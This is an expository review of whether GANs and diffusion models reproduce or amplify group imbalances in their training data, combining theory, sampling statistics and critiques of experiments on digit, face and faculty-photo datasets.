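# Do generative models reproduce or amplify imbalance in their training data? Evidence from class and group experiments

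## What it means for a generator to reproduce or amplify a skew

A generative model learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs, medical scans or rows of a table, and produces new examples of the same kind. These collections are rarely balanced. A set of face photographs may contain more men than women, and a set of hospital records may contain more patients from one ethnic group than from another. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning, and engineers who use generated data in place of real data, want to know whether the imbalance in a model's output is larger than, smaller than or the same as the imbalance in its training data.

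Suppose a model is trained on images that are 70% group A and 30% group B, and then generates 10,000 new images. If about 7,000 of them show group A, the model has reproduced the imbalance. If 8,000 do, it has amplified the imbalance, and group B's share has fallen from 30% to 20%. If 6,000 do, it has reduced the imbalance. Telling these cases apart requires counting the images by group, because each image on its own might be a flawless picture of an A or a B.

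A group's *training share* is its proportion of the training data, and its *generated share* is its proportion of the trained model's samples. *Reproduction* means the two shares are equal within measurement error. *Amplification* means the majority's generated share is higher than its training share, and *reduction* means it is lower. In the example, a generated share of 80% is amplification and one of 60% is reduction.

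A change in a group's share can be measured as a difference or as a ratio. If group A goes from 70% of the training data to 80% of the generated samples, and group B makes up the rest, the difference is +10 percentage points for A and −10 for B. The ratio of generated to training share is 1.14 for A and 0.67 for B. The choice between the two measures matters a good deal when the skew is strong. If a majority rises from 95% to 99%, it gains only 4 points, but the minority loses four fifths of its share, falling from 5% to 1%.

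Published measures are mostly variants of the difference. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) averages its absolute value over many attributes, so the summary figure shows how far the shares moved but not in which direction. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compares distances from an even split using |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. A move from 70 to 80 scores +10, as before, but a move from 70 to 25 scores +5 even though women have gone from a majority to a small minority. The paper therefore excludes occupations in which the direction flips.

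### Why a perfect model reproduces

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the field, explains that training a generative model minimises a discrepancy between two probability distributions, the data's and the model's. Those distributions include the proportions of the groups, so a majority of A in the training data is not in itself a reason to expect the model to amplify that majority. It would be a reason if the model were scored on how often it correctly guessed the group of the next training image. If 70% of the images were in group A, the model would then score best by answering "A" every time, and it would be right 70% of the time.

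The most common discrepancy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and minimising it amounts to maximising the average log-probability that the model assigns to the training examples. Suppose a model already draws perfect As and perfect Bs, so that only the generated share g of group A remains free. The average log-probability then depends on g through

0.7 × ln(g) + 0.3 × ln(1 − g),

which peaks at exactly g = 0.7. At g = 0.8 it is lower by 0.028, and at g = 0.6 by 0.022. As g approaches 1 it falls without limit, because the model then gives almost no probability to three training examples in ten. Playing safe is the worst available strategy.

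For groups that do not overlap, the full divergence splits into separate parts. Writing t for the training share of group A,

divergence = [t × ln(t/g) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t)/(1 − g))] + t × (error within A) + (1 − t) × (error within B).

The bracketed term depends only on the groups' shares, and the other terms depend only on how well the model renders each group. All of these terms must be zero when the model fits the data perfectly, so a perfect model reproduces the skew in its training data.

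Generative adversarial networks (GANs) reach the same optimum through a different training method. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced them as a pair of networks. The generator turns random noise into a sample, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the training data. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to better separate real from generated samples and updating the generator to make the discriminator err more often.

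A discriminator can use a wrong class share to tell real from generated images better than chance, even when every image is flawless. In a pool with equal numbers of real and generated images, where As make up 70% of the real ones and 80% of the generated ones, an A is real with probability 70/150, or 47%, and a B with probability 30/50, or 60%. Since a good discriminator rates Bs as more likely to be real, the generator's updates favour producing more of them, until the generated share of As falls to 70% and both probabilities reach 50%. Goodfellow and colleagues proved more generally that, given an optimal discriminator, the generator's loss reaches its minimum only when its distribution equals the data's. The signal is faint, however, because even the best possible discriminator for the example pool, which calls every A fake and every B real, would be right only 55% of the time.

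**Diffusion models** are the other main family of generators. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) describes how they work. In training, random noise of strength σ, the *noise level*, is added to clean images, and a network learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. Subtracting the noisy image from that estimate and dividing by σ² gives the *score*, the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. Generation starts from pure noise at a high noise level and repeatedly moves along the score while lowering the noise, until a clean image remains.

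The procedure that carries out these steps is the *sampler*. It may be deterministic, so that the starting noise fixes the final image, or it may add fresh noise along the way. With a perfect score and exact steps, both kinds produce samples from the training distribution, including its *mixture weights*, the mathematical counterpart of group shares. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* that adding noise doesn't change these weights. If 70% of the training images belong to group A, then 70% of the noisy images at every noise level come from group A, and running the process backwards with the exact score returns the same 70%.

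**With and without labels.** Both families can be unconditional or conditional. An unconditional model receives only noise, so the group of each sample depends on the noise, the network and the sampler. A conditional model also receives a class label or a text prompt. If the label names the group, the user sets each group's share by choosing how often to request it, so that share can't show whether the model reproduces or amplifies a skew. Skew can still be measured in attributes the label doesn't specify. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) uses a face dataset with the labels "young" and "old", in which 95% of the young faces are female. It requests young faces from the model and compares the proportion of women among them with the proportion in the dataset. Conditional diffusion models often add *guidance*, a setting that strengthens the influence of the label or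 prompt and tends to reduce variety. Zhang and colleagues chose unconditional models so that guidance could not affect their counts.

### Where a real model can depart from the ideal

The arguments that a generator reproduces the skew in its training data assume unlimited data, unlimited network capacity, complete training, an exact sampler and error-free counting, none of which real experiments have.

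Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, explain that a diffusion model that fitted its finite training set perfectly would learn the score of those exact images and generate only copies of them. With an exact sampler, it would preserve the 70/30 split. Practical models avoid copying because training ends, or the network's capacity runs out, before they fit the data that closely. On small greyscale faces, the networks in the paper produced good images after about 100,000 training steps regardless of the size of the training set, but began copying only after roughly 300 steps per training image. Between these two points, the network has a smoother approximation of the score, which lets it generate new images. The proof of reproduction does not strictly apply to this approximation, so experiments are needed to test whether it keeps the proportions.

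Limited capacity and imperfect training can also make a generator's distribution differ from that of its training data. The theorem of Goodfellow and colleagues assumes that training can adjust the generator's distribution freely. In practice, a generator can represent only a limited family of distributions, and training adjusts it through network parameters, where it can get stuck in several places. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that a generator can collapse, mapping many different noise inputs to the same output. This reduces the variety of its outputs and could remove much of a minority group.

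In diffusion models, the sampler adds its own error. Dennehy and colleagues separate the error in the learned score from the error that comes from following that score in a finite number of steps. The second error can change whether a model reduces or amplifies a skew. Roos and colleagues got both outcomes from the same trained network by changing the sampler settings. A generated share is therefore a property of the network and sampler together.

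Generated images don't come with group labels, so to count the images in each group, most researchers use an attribute classifier, a separate model that assigns each image to a group. The classifier's errors alone can shift the measured share.

### How many samples a verdict needs

Even an ideal model with perfect labels will rarely give exactly 7,000 As in 10,000 draws. The half-widths below come from the 95% interval p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion counted from n independent samples. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives this as the most frequently used expression.

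| Samples counted | True share 70% | True share 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points | ±5.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | ±0.6 points |

A model that faithfully reproduces a 70/30 split may well produce 62 or 78 As in 100 samples, so a count of 78 is no evidence of amplification. With 1,000 samples, 78% would be far outside the 95% interval. Halving the interval takes four times as many samples, and estimating a 70% share to within one percentage point takes about 8,000.

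The simple formula is unreliable for very small groups. For one minority image among 100, it gives an interval from about −1% to 3%, even though a share cannot be negative. NIST recommends the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. Roos and colleagues, who work with minorities of a few per cent, use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a conservative method calculated directly from the binomial distribution.

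The table also assumes that the training share is known exactly, which is true when the dataset is labeled. If both shares are estimated from 10,000 images each, the uncertainty in their difference grows to about ±1.3 points. Zhang and colleagues checked for sampling error by drawing subsets of 10,000 real images from their held-out data and comparing each subset's attribute shares with those of the full set. The gaps were much smaller than the gap between generated and real images, so sampling noise could not account for the shifts they measured.

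None of these intervals covers differences between training runs. Training starts from random network weights, visits the data in random order and, in diffusion models, adds random noise at every step, so a second run of the same recipe yields a different network. A million samples from one network measure its output precisely but don't show how much another run would differ. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same image model 25 times and drew ten sample sets from each network. FID, a standard score that compares the statistics of generated and real images, varied 3.2 times as much between networks as between sample sets from one network. That factor does not carry over to group shares, which FID does not measure. In three training runs on a dataset of celebrity faces, Zhang and colleagues saw attribute shares generally settle at the same values. Still, a claim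 about a type of model needs several training runs as well as enough samples from each.

### Share, quality and the real world

A model can generate each group in the correct share and still generate some groups worse than others. It may draw group B in the correct 30% of samples but draw it badly, with blurred faces or near-copies of a few training images. It may also draw B flawlessly but in only 10% of samples. These two failures appear in different terms of the divergence formula. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) concerns the first kind, in which unequal learning across classes leads to unequal quality or memorisation.

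Overall quality scores are a poor guide to shares. Zhang and colleagues found that a GAN with nearly the same quality score as their large diffusion model had considerably larger shifts in its attribute shares, and that the model checkpoint with the best image scores did not always have the smallest shifts. They argue that diversity scores measure whether a model covers every type of image, whereas bias concerns how often each type appears. Shares can still affect a quality score, however, because FID compares whole sets of images. Dufour and colleagues cite work by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues in which matching the class balance of the reference data improved FID without any change in perceived quality.

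A generator's output can also be compared with the real world, and the result can point the opposite way from a comparison with the training data. Suppose group A makes up 70% of the training data and half of a country's population. A generated share of 70% reproduces the training share but is 20 points away from the population share. If A instead makes up 85% of the population, a generated share of 80% amplifies the skew in the training data, yet it is closer to the population share than the training data was. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, notes that researchers adopted the term "bias amplification" to have a measure that presupposes no view about parity between groups. Zhang and colleagues define the bias of the data and the bias of the output each as a distance from some ideal share. When they subtract one from the other, the ideal cancels out, so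 the result does not depend on which ideal is chosen.

Confusing the two baselines leads to wrong conclusions about causes. Roos and colleagues give the example of a study by Bianchi and colleagues that compared the output of the image generator Stable Diffusion with real-world statistics and found social stereotypes. Such a comparison can establish that the output is skewed relative to society, but not whether the model enlarged the skew or copied it from its training images. A copied skew calls for different data, while an enlarged one calls for changes to the training or the sampler.

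## GANs trained on 70/30 digit datasets

Photographs of people seldom have reliable group labels, so even each group's share of the training data can be uncertain. Kenfack, Arapov and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* by creating the groups themselves. They inverted the colours of some images in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, so that one group had a black background and the other a white one. Images with white backgrounds made up 30% of one training set, 50% of another and 70% of a third.

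The model was a stacked GAN, a chain of generators that turns a digit's label and random noise into increasingly detailed representations and finally an image. The researchers generated 1,000 images from each trained model, 100 per digit. The label specified only the digit, so the model determined the share of each colour. The researchers counted an image as white if its average brightness was above 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This rule should make few errors because background fills most of a digit image, so the two groups differ widely in brightness.

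The paper shows a histogram of image brightness for each of ten models trained on the balanced set and five trained on each skewed set. It describes six of the ten balanced runs as uneven, with some models producing mostly white images and others mostly black ones. Most models trained on the skewed sets produced mainly images from the larger group, whether that group was white or black. Kenfack and colleagues concluded that the model does not treat groups equally, and that the discrepancy is "even more serious" when the training data are skewed.

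### What the skewed runs can establish

A model trained on a 70/30 split would produce mostly majority-group images whether it reproduced the split exactly, amplified the larger group's share to 90%, or reduced it to 55%. These cases can be distinguished only by counting the generated images from each group, and the paper has no table of those shares.

The remark about a more serious discrepancy makes sense only if the generator's output is compared with an even split rather than with the training data. Kenfack and colleagues make that comparison because they want a generator to produce all groups "at an equal rate". A 70/30 training set is already 20 points from an even split, and a generator that reproduced it perfectly would be too.

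The statement that the larger group dominated "in most cases" hints at a real departure from the 70/30 training split. Taken literally, it means that at least one of the ten models did not produce a clear majority of images from that group. A model that reproduced the split would almost never do this in 1,000 draws, and a model that amplified the imbalance would be even less likely to. The phrase may be loose, but if it is accurate, it suggests unstable training more than amplification.

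The colour swap strengthens the design because it can reveal a bias toward one colour. If white backgrounds were easier for stacked GANs to produce, white images would gain share in both skewed settings. The larger group generally dominated in both, so any bias toward one colour was too weak to override the training share.

### Lopsided runs with a faithful average

In the balanced runs, a model that produced both colours equally often would yield between 469 and 531 white images in 95% of samples of 1,000. Sampling noise therefore cannot explain a clearly lopsided histogram, so the networks must have differed even though they shared the same data and training procedure.

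A balanced dataset has no majority to amplify, but the same instability could affect training on skewed data. In the following invented example, five models are trained on data that are 70% group A.

| Training run | Generated share of A | Change from training share | Distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | +25 points | 45 points |
| 2 | 90% | +20 points | 40 points |
| 3 | 85% | +15 points | 35 points |
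| 4 | 45% | −25 points | 5 points |
| 5 | 35% | −35 points | 15 points |
| Average | 70% | 0 points | 28 points |

On average, these models reproduce the training share exactly, but none of them comes within 15 points of it. Someone who trained only the first model would report strong amplification, or a reversed skew if they had trained only the fifth. The average would still be 70% even if seven models in ten produced only As and the other three produced only Bs.

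The last column shows that the training data are 20 points from an even split, while the models are 28 points away on average. A measure that ignores direction would therefore make the models appear to amplify the imbalance, purely because the runs vary.

With a spread this wide, the 95% interval for the average of five runs is about ±35 points, so five runs are too few to distinguish faithful reproduction from an average shift of 20 points. Such an experiment needs to report the signed change for every run, along with the average and the spread.

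### How a generator can neglect a group

The usual explanation for such lopsided models is *mode dropping*. A mode is a cluster of similar examples, such as the digits on white backgrounds, and a generator drops a mode when it produces few or no examples of it. In theory, the discriminator should prevent this by responding to a wrong group share, but in practice this correction can fail at several points.

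The generator's loss is an average over images the generator has just produced, so a training image that none of them resemble has no term of its own in the loss. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) contrasts this loss, which allows a GAN to drop a mode, with maximum likelihood training, which maximises the average log-probability of the training examples and effectively prevents mode dropping.

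The generator can therefore get information about the missing group B only through the discriminator's scores. Che, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why those scores may carry little of it. While generated images still have visible flaws, the discriminator can recognise them by the flaws alone. It then gives nearly every real image a score close to 1, whether the image is an A or a B. Because both groups score about equally high, the scores do not push the generator towards the missing one. A wrong group share has only a faint effect on the scores, which the effect of such obvious flaws easily masks.

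The generator also learns locally: each update changes an output slightly, in the direction that raises its score. An unfinished image that already resembles an A becomes a better A, and only an image already close to a B moves towards B. If few noise inputs produce images close to a B, few updates improve the Bs, and the generator remains poor at making them. Che and colleagues argue that large modes are more likely to attract the generator's updates. That would favour the majority when the data are skewed. If the two groups are equally large and equally difficult, the random starting point could determine which one gains the advantage.

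*Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (2020) reduces the problem to two training examples, x₁ and x₂, and a generator that produces two points. Both points may land on x₁. To cover x₂, one of them would have to leave x₁ and cross the empty space in between, where the discriminator can identify it with certainty. The original GAN loss, which the generator tries to minimise, can be worked out for an ideal discriminator in each position:

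- Both points on x₁: −0.95
- One point on x₁ and the other in between: −0.69
- One point on each example: −1.39

The last arrangement is the best, but the generator must pass through a worse one to reach it. A generator that moves only in small, improving steps therefore stays in the collapsed position, which the paper proves is a strict local minimum of the original loss.

When the discriminator responds to the missing group, the correction can overshoot. If it lowers the scores of all As together, the generator may shift many outputs towards B and reverse the imbalance. Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2017), in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, saw behaviour consistent with this. They trained five types of GAN without labels on class-balanced face and scene images, then used a classifier to count the outputs in each class. All five produced uneven class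 shares. In two of them the dominant class varied widely during training, while in a third the same classes dominated throughout. Which group a model overproduces may therefore depend on when training stops as well as on where it starts.

Randomness in training also appears to matter. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) found that removing this randomness largely prevented mode dropping when the loss and the distribution of input noise stayed the same. Another explanation, that the discriminator is too small to detect missing modes, fits the digit experiment poorly. The theorem behind it concerns data with an enormous number of modes, and even a very small network can tell a black background from a white one.

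Mode dropping also depends on the loss used to train a GAN. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, compared two losses on images of three digits, with all 1,000 combinations equally common. The classic loss lets the discriminator separate all real images from all generated ones with a single boundary. The alternative, a paired loss, scores each generated image relative to a real one, which in effect keeps a boundary near every real example. With the same stabilising penalties, the GAN trained with the classic loss produced 693 of the combinations, while the one trained with the paired loss produced all 1,000.

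The paired model produced every combination, but not in equal shares. Its divergence from a uniform distribution was 0.078, which means that each combination's share was typically off by roughly 40%, including some counting noise. Results on faces also vary between GANs. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) found that one GAN preserved its training shares. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) found that GANs kept shares better than diffusion models, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that BigGAN kept them less well.

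### Darkened house numbers and celebrity faces

Kenfack and colleagues repeated their balanced experiment on SVHN, which contains 73,257 colour photographs of house-number digits, after darkening half of the images. They trained five generators and reported that in most cases the output was concentrated in one group. Brightness is a less reliable indicator of group here than in MNIST, because an unaltered photograph taken in poor light can be as dark as a darkened one.

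*RepFair-GAN* (Kenfack, Sabbagh and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same lead author, used a trained classifier with 98% accuracy for this task and drew 10,000 images from each model. An ordinary GAN trained on balanced SVHN data produced 60% darkened images and 40% normal ones. On balanced MNIST data, a GAN that received the digit's label favoured black backgrounds by about 18 percentage points. The paper averages its shares over repeated runs, but gives the number of runs as seven in one passage and ten in another.

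If the direction of the lean were random, averaging across runs should remove most of it. The remaining gaps suggest that one group was systematically easier for the models to produce. Santurkar and colleagues also noticed that different GANs often converged on the same classes. But the averages alone are weak evidence. If single runs varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of ten would have a 95% interval of about ±14 points, wide enough to include an even split.

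The 2022 paper attributes the imbalance to the discriminator's *gradients*, the vectors used to update its parameters after each batch of images. The group whose gradients grew longer during training ended up with the larger share of generated images. Kenfack and colleagues therefore fed the discriminator real images from one group at a time, alternating between groups, and capped the length of the gradients. The gap on MNIST fell from 18 points to 3. When they raised the cap so far that it had little effect, the imbalance returned despite the alternation, which supports their explanation for balanced data.

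The skewed experiments are harder to interpret because the larger group always consisted of the darkened images, which the ordinary GAN had already favoured when the groups were equal. With minorities of 20%, 30% and 40%, the GAN strongly favoured the darkened images, but this could be due to their majority status, whatever made them easier, or both. Exchanging the groups, as in the MNIST study of 2021, would have separated these causes. The alternating batches also showed the discriminator equal numbers from each group, so the output on skewed data should be more balanced even without the cap.

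The 2021 paper's last experiment uses CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, and ProGAN, a GAN that learns to generate small images first and then increases the resolution. Kenfack and colleagues report that women make up 61.4% of the data and that the model generated mostly women, as exact reproduction would again do. The training share is itself uncertain, since *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) gives 58.32% for its CelebA training data. Kenfack and colleagues also noticed few dark-skinned faces among the generated images, most of them of worse quality, but they give neither a training share nor a generated share for that group.

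### Engineering faculty photographs

Two experiments on faces provide numbers. The first, *Imagining an Engineer* (Jain, Manikonda and colleagues, 2018), used 13,634 face photographs from the faculty pages of eight American universities and the Google Scholar profiles of AI researchers. The team trained DCGAN, an early and widely used image GAN, on these photographs, then drew 60 real and 60 generated faces at random. Fifteen paid raters judged each face, and a label counted if at least eight of them chose it.

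For the second, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (*Imperfect ImaGANation*, 2020) gathered 17,245 photographs of engineering professors. They trained DCGAN and ProGAN from three random starting points each and took 50 images from every trained network. Raters again labeled the images by majority vote. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Experiment | Label | Real photographs | Generated images |
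|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, DCGAN | Feminine | 16.67% (10 of 60) | 5.08% (3 of 59) |
| 2018, DCGAN | Non-white | 30.91% (17 of 55) | 13.56% (8 of 59) |
| 2020, DCGAN | Feminine | 20% (10 of 50) | 6.67% (10 of 150) |
| 2020, DCGAN | Non-white | 24% (12 of 50) | 1.33% (2 of 150) |
| 2020, ProGAN | Non-white | 24% (12 of 50) | 11.33% (17 of 150) |

All five comparisons point towards amplification, but the strength of the evidence varies. In the 2018 study, the number of feminine faces fell from 10 images to 3. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07 for this fall and about 0.04 for non-white faces. Neither result accounts for differences between training runs.

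The 2020 DCGAN result for non-white faces is much stronger. Only 2 of the 150 generated images, 50 from each of three networks, were labeled non-white, so no network exceeded 4%. The real share is estimated from only 50 photographs, but its 95% Wilson interval, about 14% to 37%, lies entirely above 4%. All three networks underproduced non-white faces, so a mixture of runs leaning in opposite directions cannot explain the result.

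The same reasoning fails for feminine faces because the 10 images could have come evenly from the three networks, or all from one network that reproduced the 20% share while the other two produced none. The published p-value of 0.0032 was calculated as if the 150 images were draws from a single source, so it doesn't account for the second possibility. For non-white faces from ProGAN, Jain and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.001, but the same one-tailed test on the counts above gives about 0.014. They also report that ProGAN did not collapse on gender.

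Image quality may account for part of the decline. The generated faces were only 64 by 64 pixels, and in 2018 the raters agreed less about them than about the photographs. Overall agreement was only 0.33 for skin colour, compared with 0.77 for gender, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In that experiment, every face, real or generated, received at least one vote for "masculine". If blurring makes women's faces harder to recognise as female, majority voting can lower the share of faces labelled feminine even when the generator has produced just as many women.

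### What Zhao and colleagues measured

*Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studies *inductive bias*, the assumptions that determine how a learning algorithm generalises beyond its examples. It is also often cited as evidence of amplification, which is a different question. For example, *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (Tan, Shen and Zhou, 2020) cites it as finding that a GAN "will usually carry and amplify the bias existing in the training data". The 2020 paper's own measurements concern the face generator StyleGAN2.

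Zhao and colleagues trained GANs and variational autoencoders, which learn by compressing and reconstructing images, on simple artificial pictures. When every training picture contained six dots, the models produced pictures with four to nine. When each training circle was either 30% or 40% red, the most common output was about 35% red, which no training circle was. The models thus produced values near those in the training data, but the experiments did not test whether they overproduce a majority group and underproduce a minority.

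In the paper's experiments that measured how often each kind of object appears, the models approximately reproduced the training frequencies. In one set of rendered scenes, a particular shape occurred in only a quarter of the available colours. The models sometimes generated that shape in new colours, but each shape still appeared about as often as in the training data. In other experiments, the models covered essentially all the combinations of features in the training data. This is weaker evidence about shares, because a combination counted as covered if the models generated it with at least a tenth of its training probability.

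The choice of GAN also limits what the paper can show about mode dropping. Zhao and colleagues used a GAN with a more stable loss throughout, and they write in an appendix that they rejected DCGAN because it suffered from "severe mode missing". When Jain and colleagues trained DCGAN on images of engineering professors, 2 of 150 generated faces were non-white.

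## StyleGAN2 and the racial make-up of face datasets

StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2020, largely removed the blurring that made the generated images of engineering professors hard to classify. It produced realistic faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and was the usual choice for face generation until diffusion models overtook it. Two teams compared the make-up of its output with that of its training data and reached different conclusions. In 2020, Tan and colleagues found that every imbalance they measured was larger in the output. Two years later, Maluleke and colleagues found that the generator preserved racial proportions.

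Both teams worked with FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ), a set of 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced the dataset and the first StyleGAN, warns that FFHQ inherits "all the biases of that website". In a StyleGAN generator, a small network turns random noise into a list of numbers, the *latent code* w, and a larger network turns that code into a face. When no label specifies the group, a group's share of the generated faces is the share of latent codes that produce faces of that group.

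### From divergences to shares

Tan and colleagues drew 10,000 faces from the published StyleGAN2 model and labelled them with off-the-shelf classifiers. Their table doesn't give shares. It gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the measured split and an even one, which for two groups with shares p and 1 − p is

divergence = ln(2) + p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p).

The divergence is 0 for a 50/50 split, 0.19 for 80/20, 0.25 for 84/16, and 0.69 when one group is missing. Solving the formula for p converts the published divergences into approximate group shares.

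| Attribute | Share of FFHQ | Share of StyleGAN2 output | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with eyeglasses | 20% | 16% | −4 points | 0.80 |
| Black faces | 2.5% | 1.8% | −0.7 points | 0.72 |
| Larger age group | 63% | 67% | +4 points | 1.06 |

These numbers assume natural logarithms, since the paper doesn't state the base. Its opening figure allows a rough check, because young people with eyeglasses make up 3.0% of the generated faces there. If the young are the larger age group, that percentage and the shares in the table imply a divergence of about 0.41 for the four combinations of age and eyeglasses. This is closer to the published value of 0.45 than the 0.53 that base-2 logarithms would imply. Base 2 would also put Black faces at almost 9% of FFHQ, more than twice the 4% that human raters found for Maluleke and colleagues. Natural logarithms are therefore more likely, but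 not certain. The choice has little effect on the changes, each of which would differ from the one in the table by less than a point with base 2.

All three changes amplify the imbalance in the training data, and sampling noise can't explain them. With 10,000 images, the 95% interval is about ±0.7 percentage points for eyeglasses and ±0.3 for Black faces. Labeling errors are a more serious concern. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may be biased or wrong, and a classifier that misses eyeglasses more often in generated faces than in photographs would produce the same pattern.

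*FairStyle* (Karakas, Dirik and colleagues, 2022) found smaller changes in a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ. Eyeglasses appeared on 22% of the training faces and 20% of the generated ones. Young faces fell from 72% to 70%, and the male share was 42% in both. The larger age group lost two points in this count but gained four in the count by Tan and colleagues. The main text reports a sample of 10,000 images, which would put both two-point changes outside sampling error, but an appendix reports 1,000, which would not. Either way, two teams using similar tools found age shifting in opposite directions, so a change of a few points in a classifier's count is weak evidence about the generator.

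Tan and colleagues also showed that StyleGAN2 could generate the groups it seldom produced. Their method leaves the generator unchanged and alters only which latent codes it receives. They located the boundary between, for example, faces with and without eyeglasses, moved codes across it, and sampled equally from each group of codes. For the four combinations of gender and eyeglasses, the divergence from an even split fell from 0.281 to 0.004. Image quality declined somewhat, with the average FID within the four groups rising from 23 to 28 (lower is better). The imbalance in ordinary output thus arose because random codes rarely landed in the minority's region.

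### Human raters and controlled splits

Maluleke and colleagues used human labels instead of the classifier's for their main comparison. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each face as Black, white, another race or impossible to determine. The labels describe perceived race only. In a random sample of 1,000 FFHQ photographs, workers labelled 69% of faces as white, 4% as Black and 27% as another race.

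The team also built training sets with known racial proportions from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs labelled by race, gender and age. Each set held 12,000 images, with Black and white faces in a ratio of 20/80, 50/50 or 80/20. The team trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for smaller datasets, on each set at 128 by 128 pixels. Workers then labelled 1,000 images from each model. The shares below count only faces labelled Black or white.

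| Training data | Black share in training | Black share in output |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | about 5.5% | 5.7% ± 1.7 |
| FairFace, 20/80 | 20% | 20.7% ± 3.1 |
| FairFace, 50/50 | 50% | 51.3% ± 3.7 |
| FairFace, 80/20 | 80% | 78.4% ± 3.1 |

Every training share lies inside the 95% interval for the output, so Maluleke and colleagues concluded that the generators preserve the training distribution. Unlike the stacked GANs trained on digits, none of the networks strongly favours one group. There was only one network for each training set, but if results varied widely between runs, all four networks would be unlikely to come within two percentage points of their training shares.

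The intervals are wide because they rest on only 660 to 720 images per model. Workers gave about a third of the faces from the FairFace models a label other than Black or white, even though these models were trained only on images of Black and white people. Across the three models, workers assigned about 18% of the images to another race and could not determine the race in 15%. Leaving these images out does not bias the count if they come from both groups in proportion, but it would overstate the Black share if a disproportionate number were really white.

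The mirrored splits offer some protection against this. Suppose that workers excluded 35% of white faces and 25% of Black ones. The true Black share in the 20/80 model would then be about 18% instead of 21%, and the true white share in the 80/20 model about 24% instead of 22%. An error that favours one race raises the minority's share in one model and lowers it in the other, so it can't produce or hide the same loss in both.

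Training on FairFace photographs does not guarantee this result with every kind of generator. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* describes a diffusion model trained on 28,760 FairFace photographs of Black and white people. White faces made up 57.5% of the training images and 66% of the output, according to a race classifier with 97% accuracy. A 3% error rate is too low to explain the 8.5-point gap unless the classifier did much worse on generated faces.

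### How far the findings conflict

A sample of 1,000 images can appear to preserve an attribute's share even if the generator shifts it slightly. The last column of the next table gives the chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level if raters had labelled 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images for each attribute and the shifts reported by Tan and colleagues were real.

| Shift | Size | 95% half-width for the difference | Chance of detection |
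|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses, 20% to 16% | 4 points | ±3.4 points | 64% |
| Larger age group, 63% to 67% | 4 points | ±4.2 points | 47% |
| Black faces, 2.5% to 1.8% | 0.7 points | ±1.3 points | 19% |

Maluleke and colleagues measured only race, so only the last row applies to their FFHQ result. They would have missed a shift of this size about four times in five. An 80% chance of detecting the fall from 2.5% to 1.8% would take about 6,700 labelled images of each kind. Their actual figures lead to much the same answer. If StyleGAN2 lost 28% of its Black faces, as the classifier counts imply, the Black share among Black and white faces would fall from 5.5% to 4.0%, which is at the lower edge of the measured interval of 4.0% to 7.4%. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other on the Black share of FFHQ output, because Maluleke and colleagues would probably have missed the small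 loss that the other paper reports.

The FairFace models are more informative because their minorities are larger. In the count by Tan and colleagues, faces with eyeglasses also started at about 20% and lost a fifth of that share. A similar loss in the FairFace models would have left the minority with 16%. The intervals for the Black minority (17.6% to 23.8%) and the white minority (18.5% to 24.7%) both exclude that figure. Pooling the two gives a minority share of about 21%, with an interval from 19% to 23%, so these networks are very unlikely to have reduced a 20% minority's share by more than one percentage point.

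This shows that StyleGAN2 does not shrink every group of that size by a fifth. It does not refute the eyeglasses result, because race and eyeglasses are different attributes and the experiments also differed in resolution, dataset, model version and labelling method. Eyeglasses are small enough that a generator can omit or half draw them and still produce a convincing face, but it cannot omit skin in the same way. This might explain why the share of faces with eyeglasses fell while the shares of racial minorities did not, though neither team tested this.

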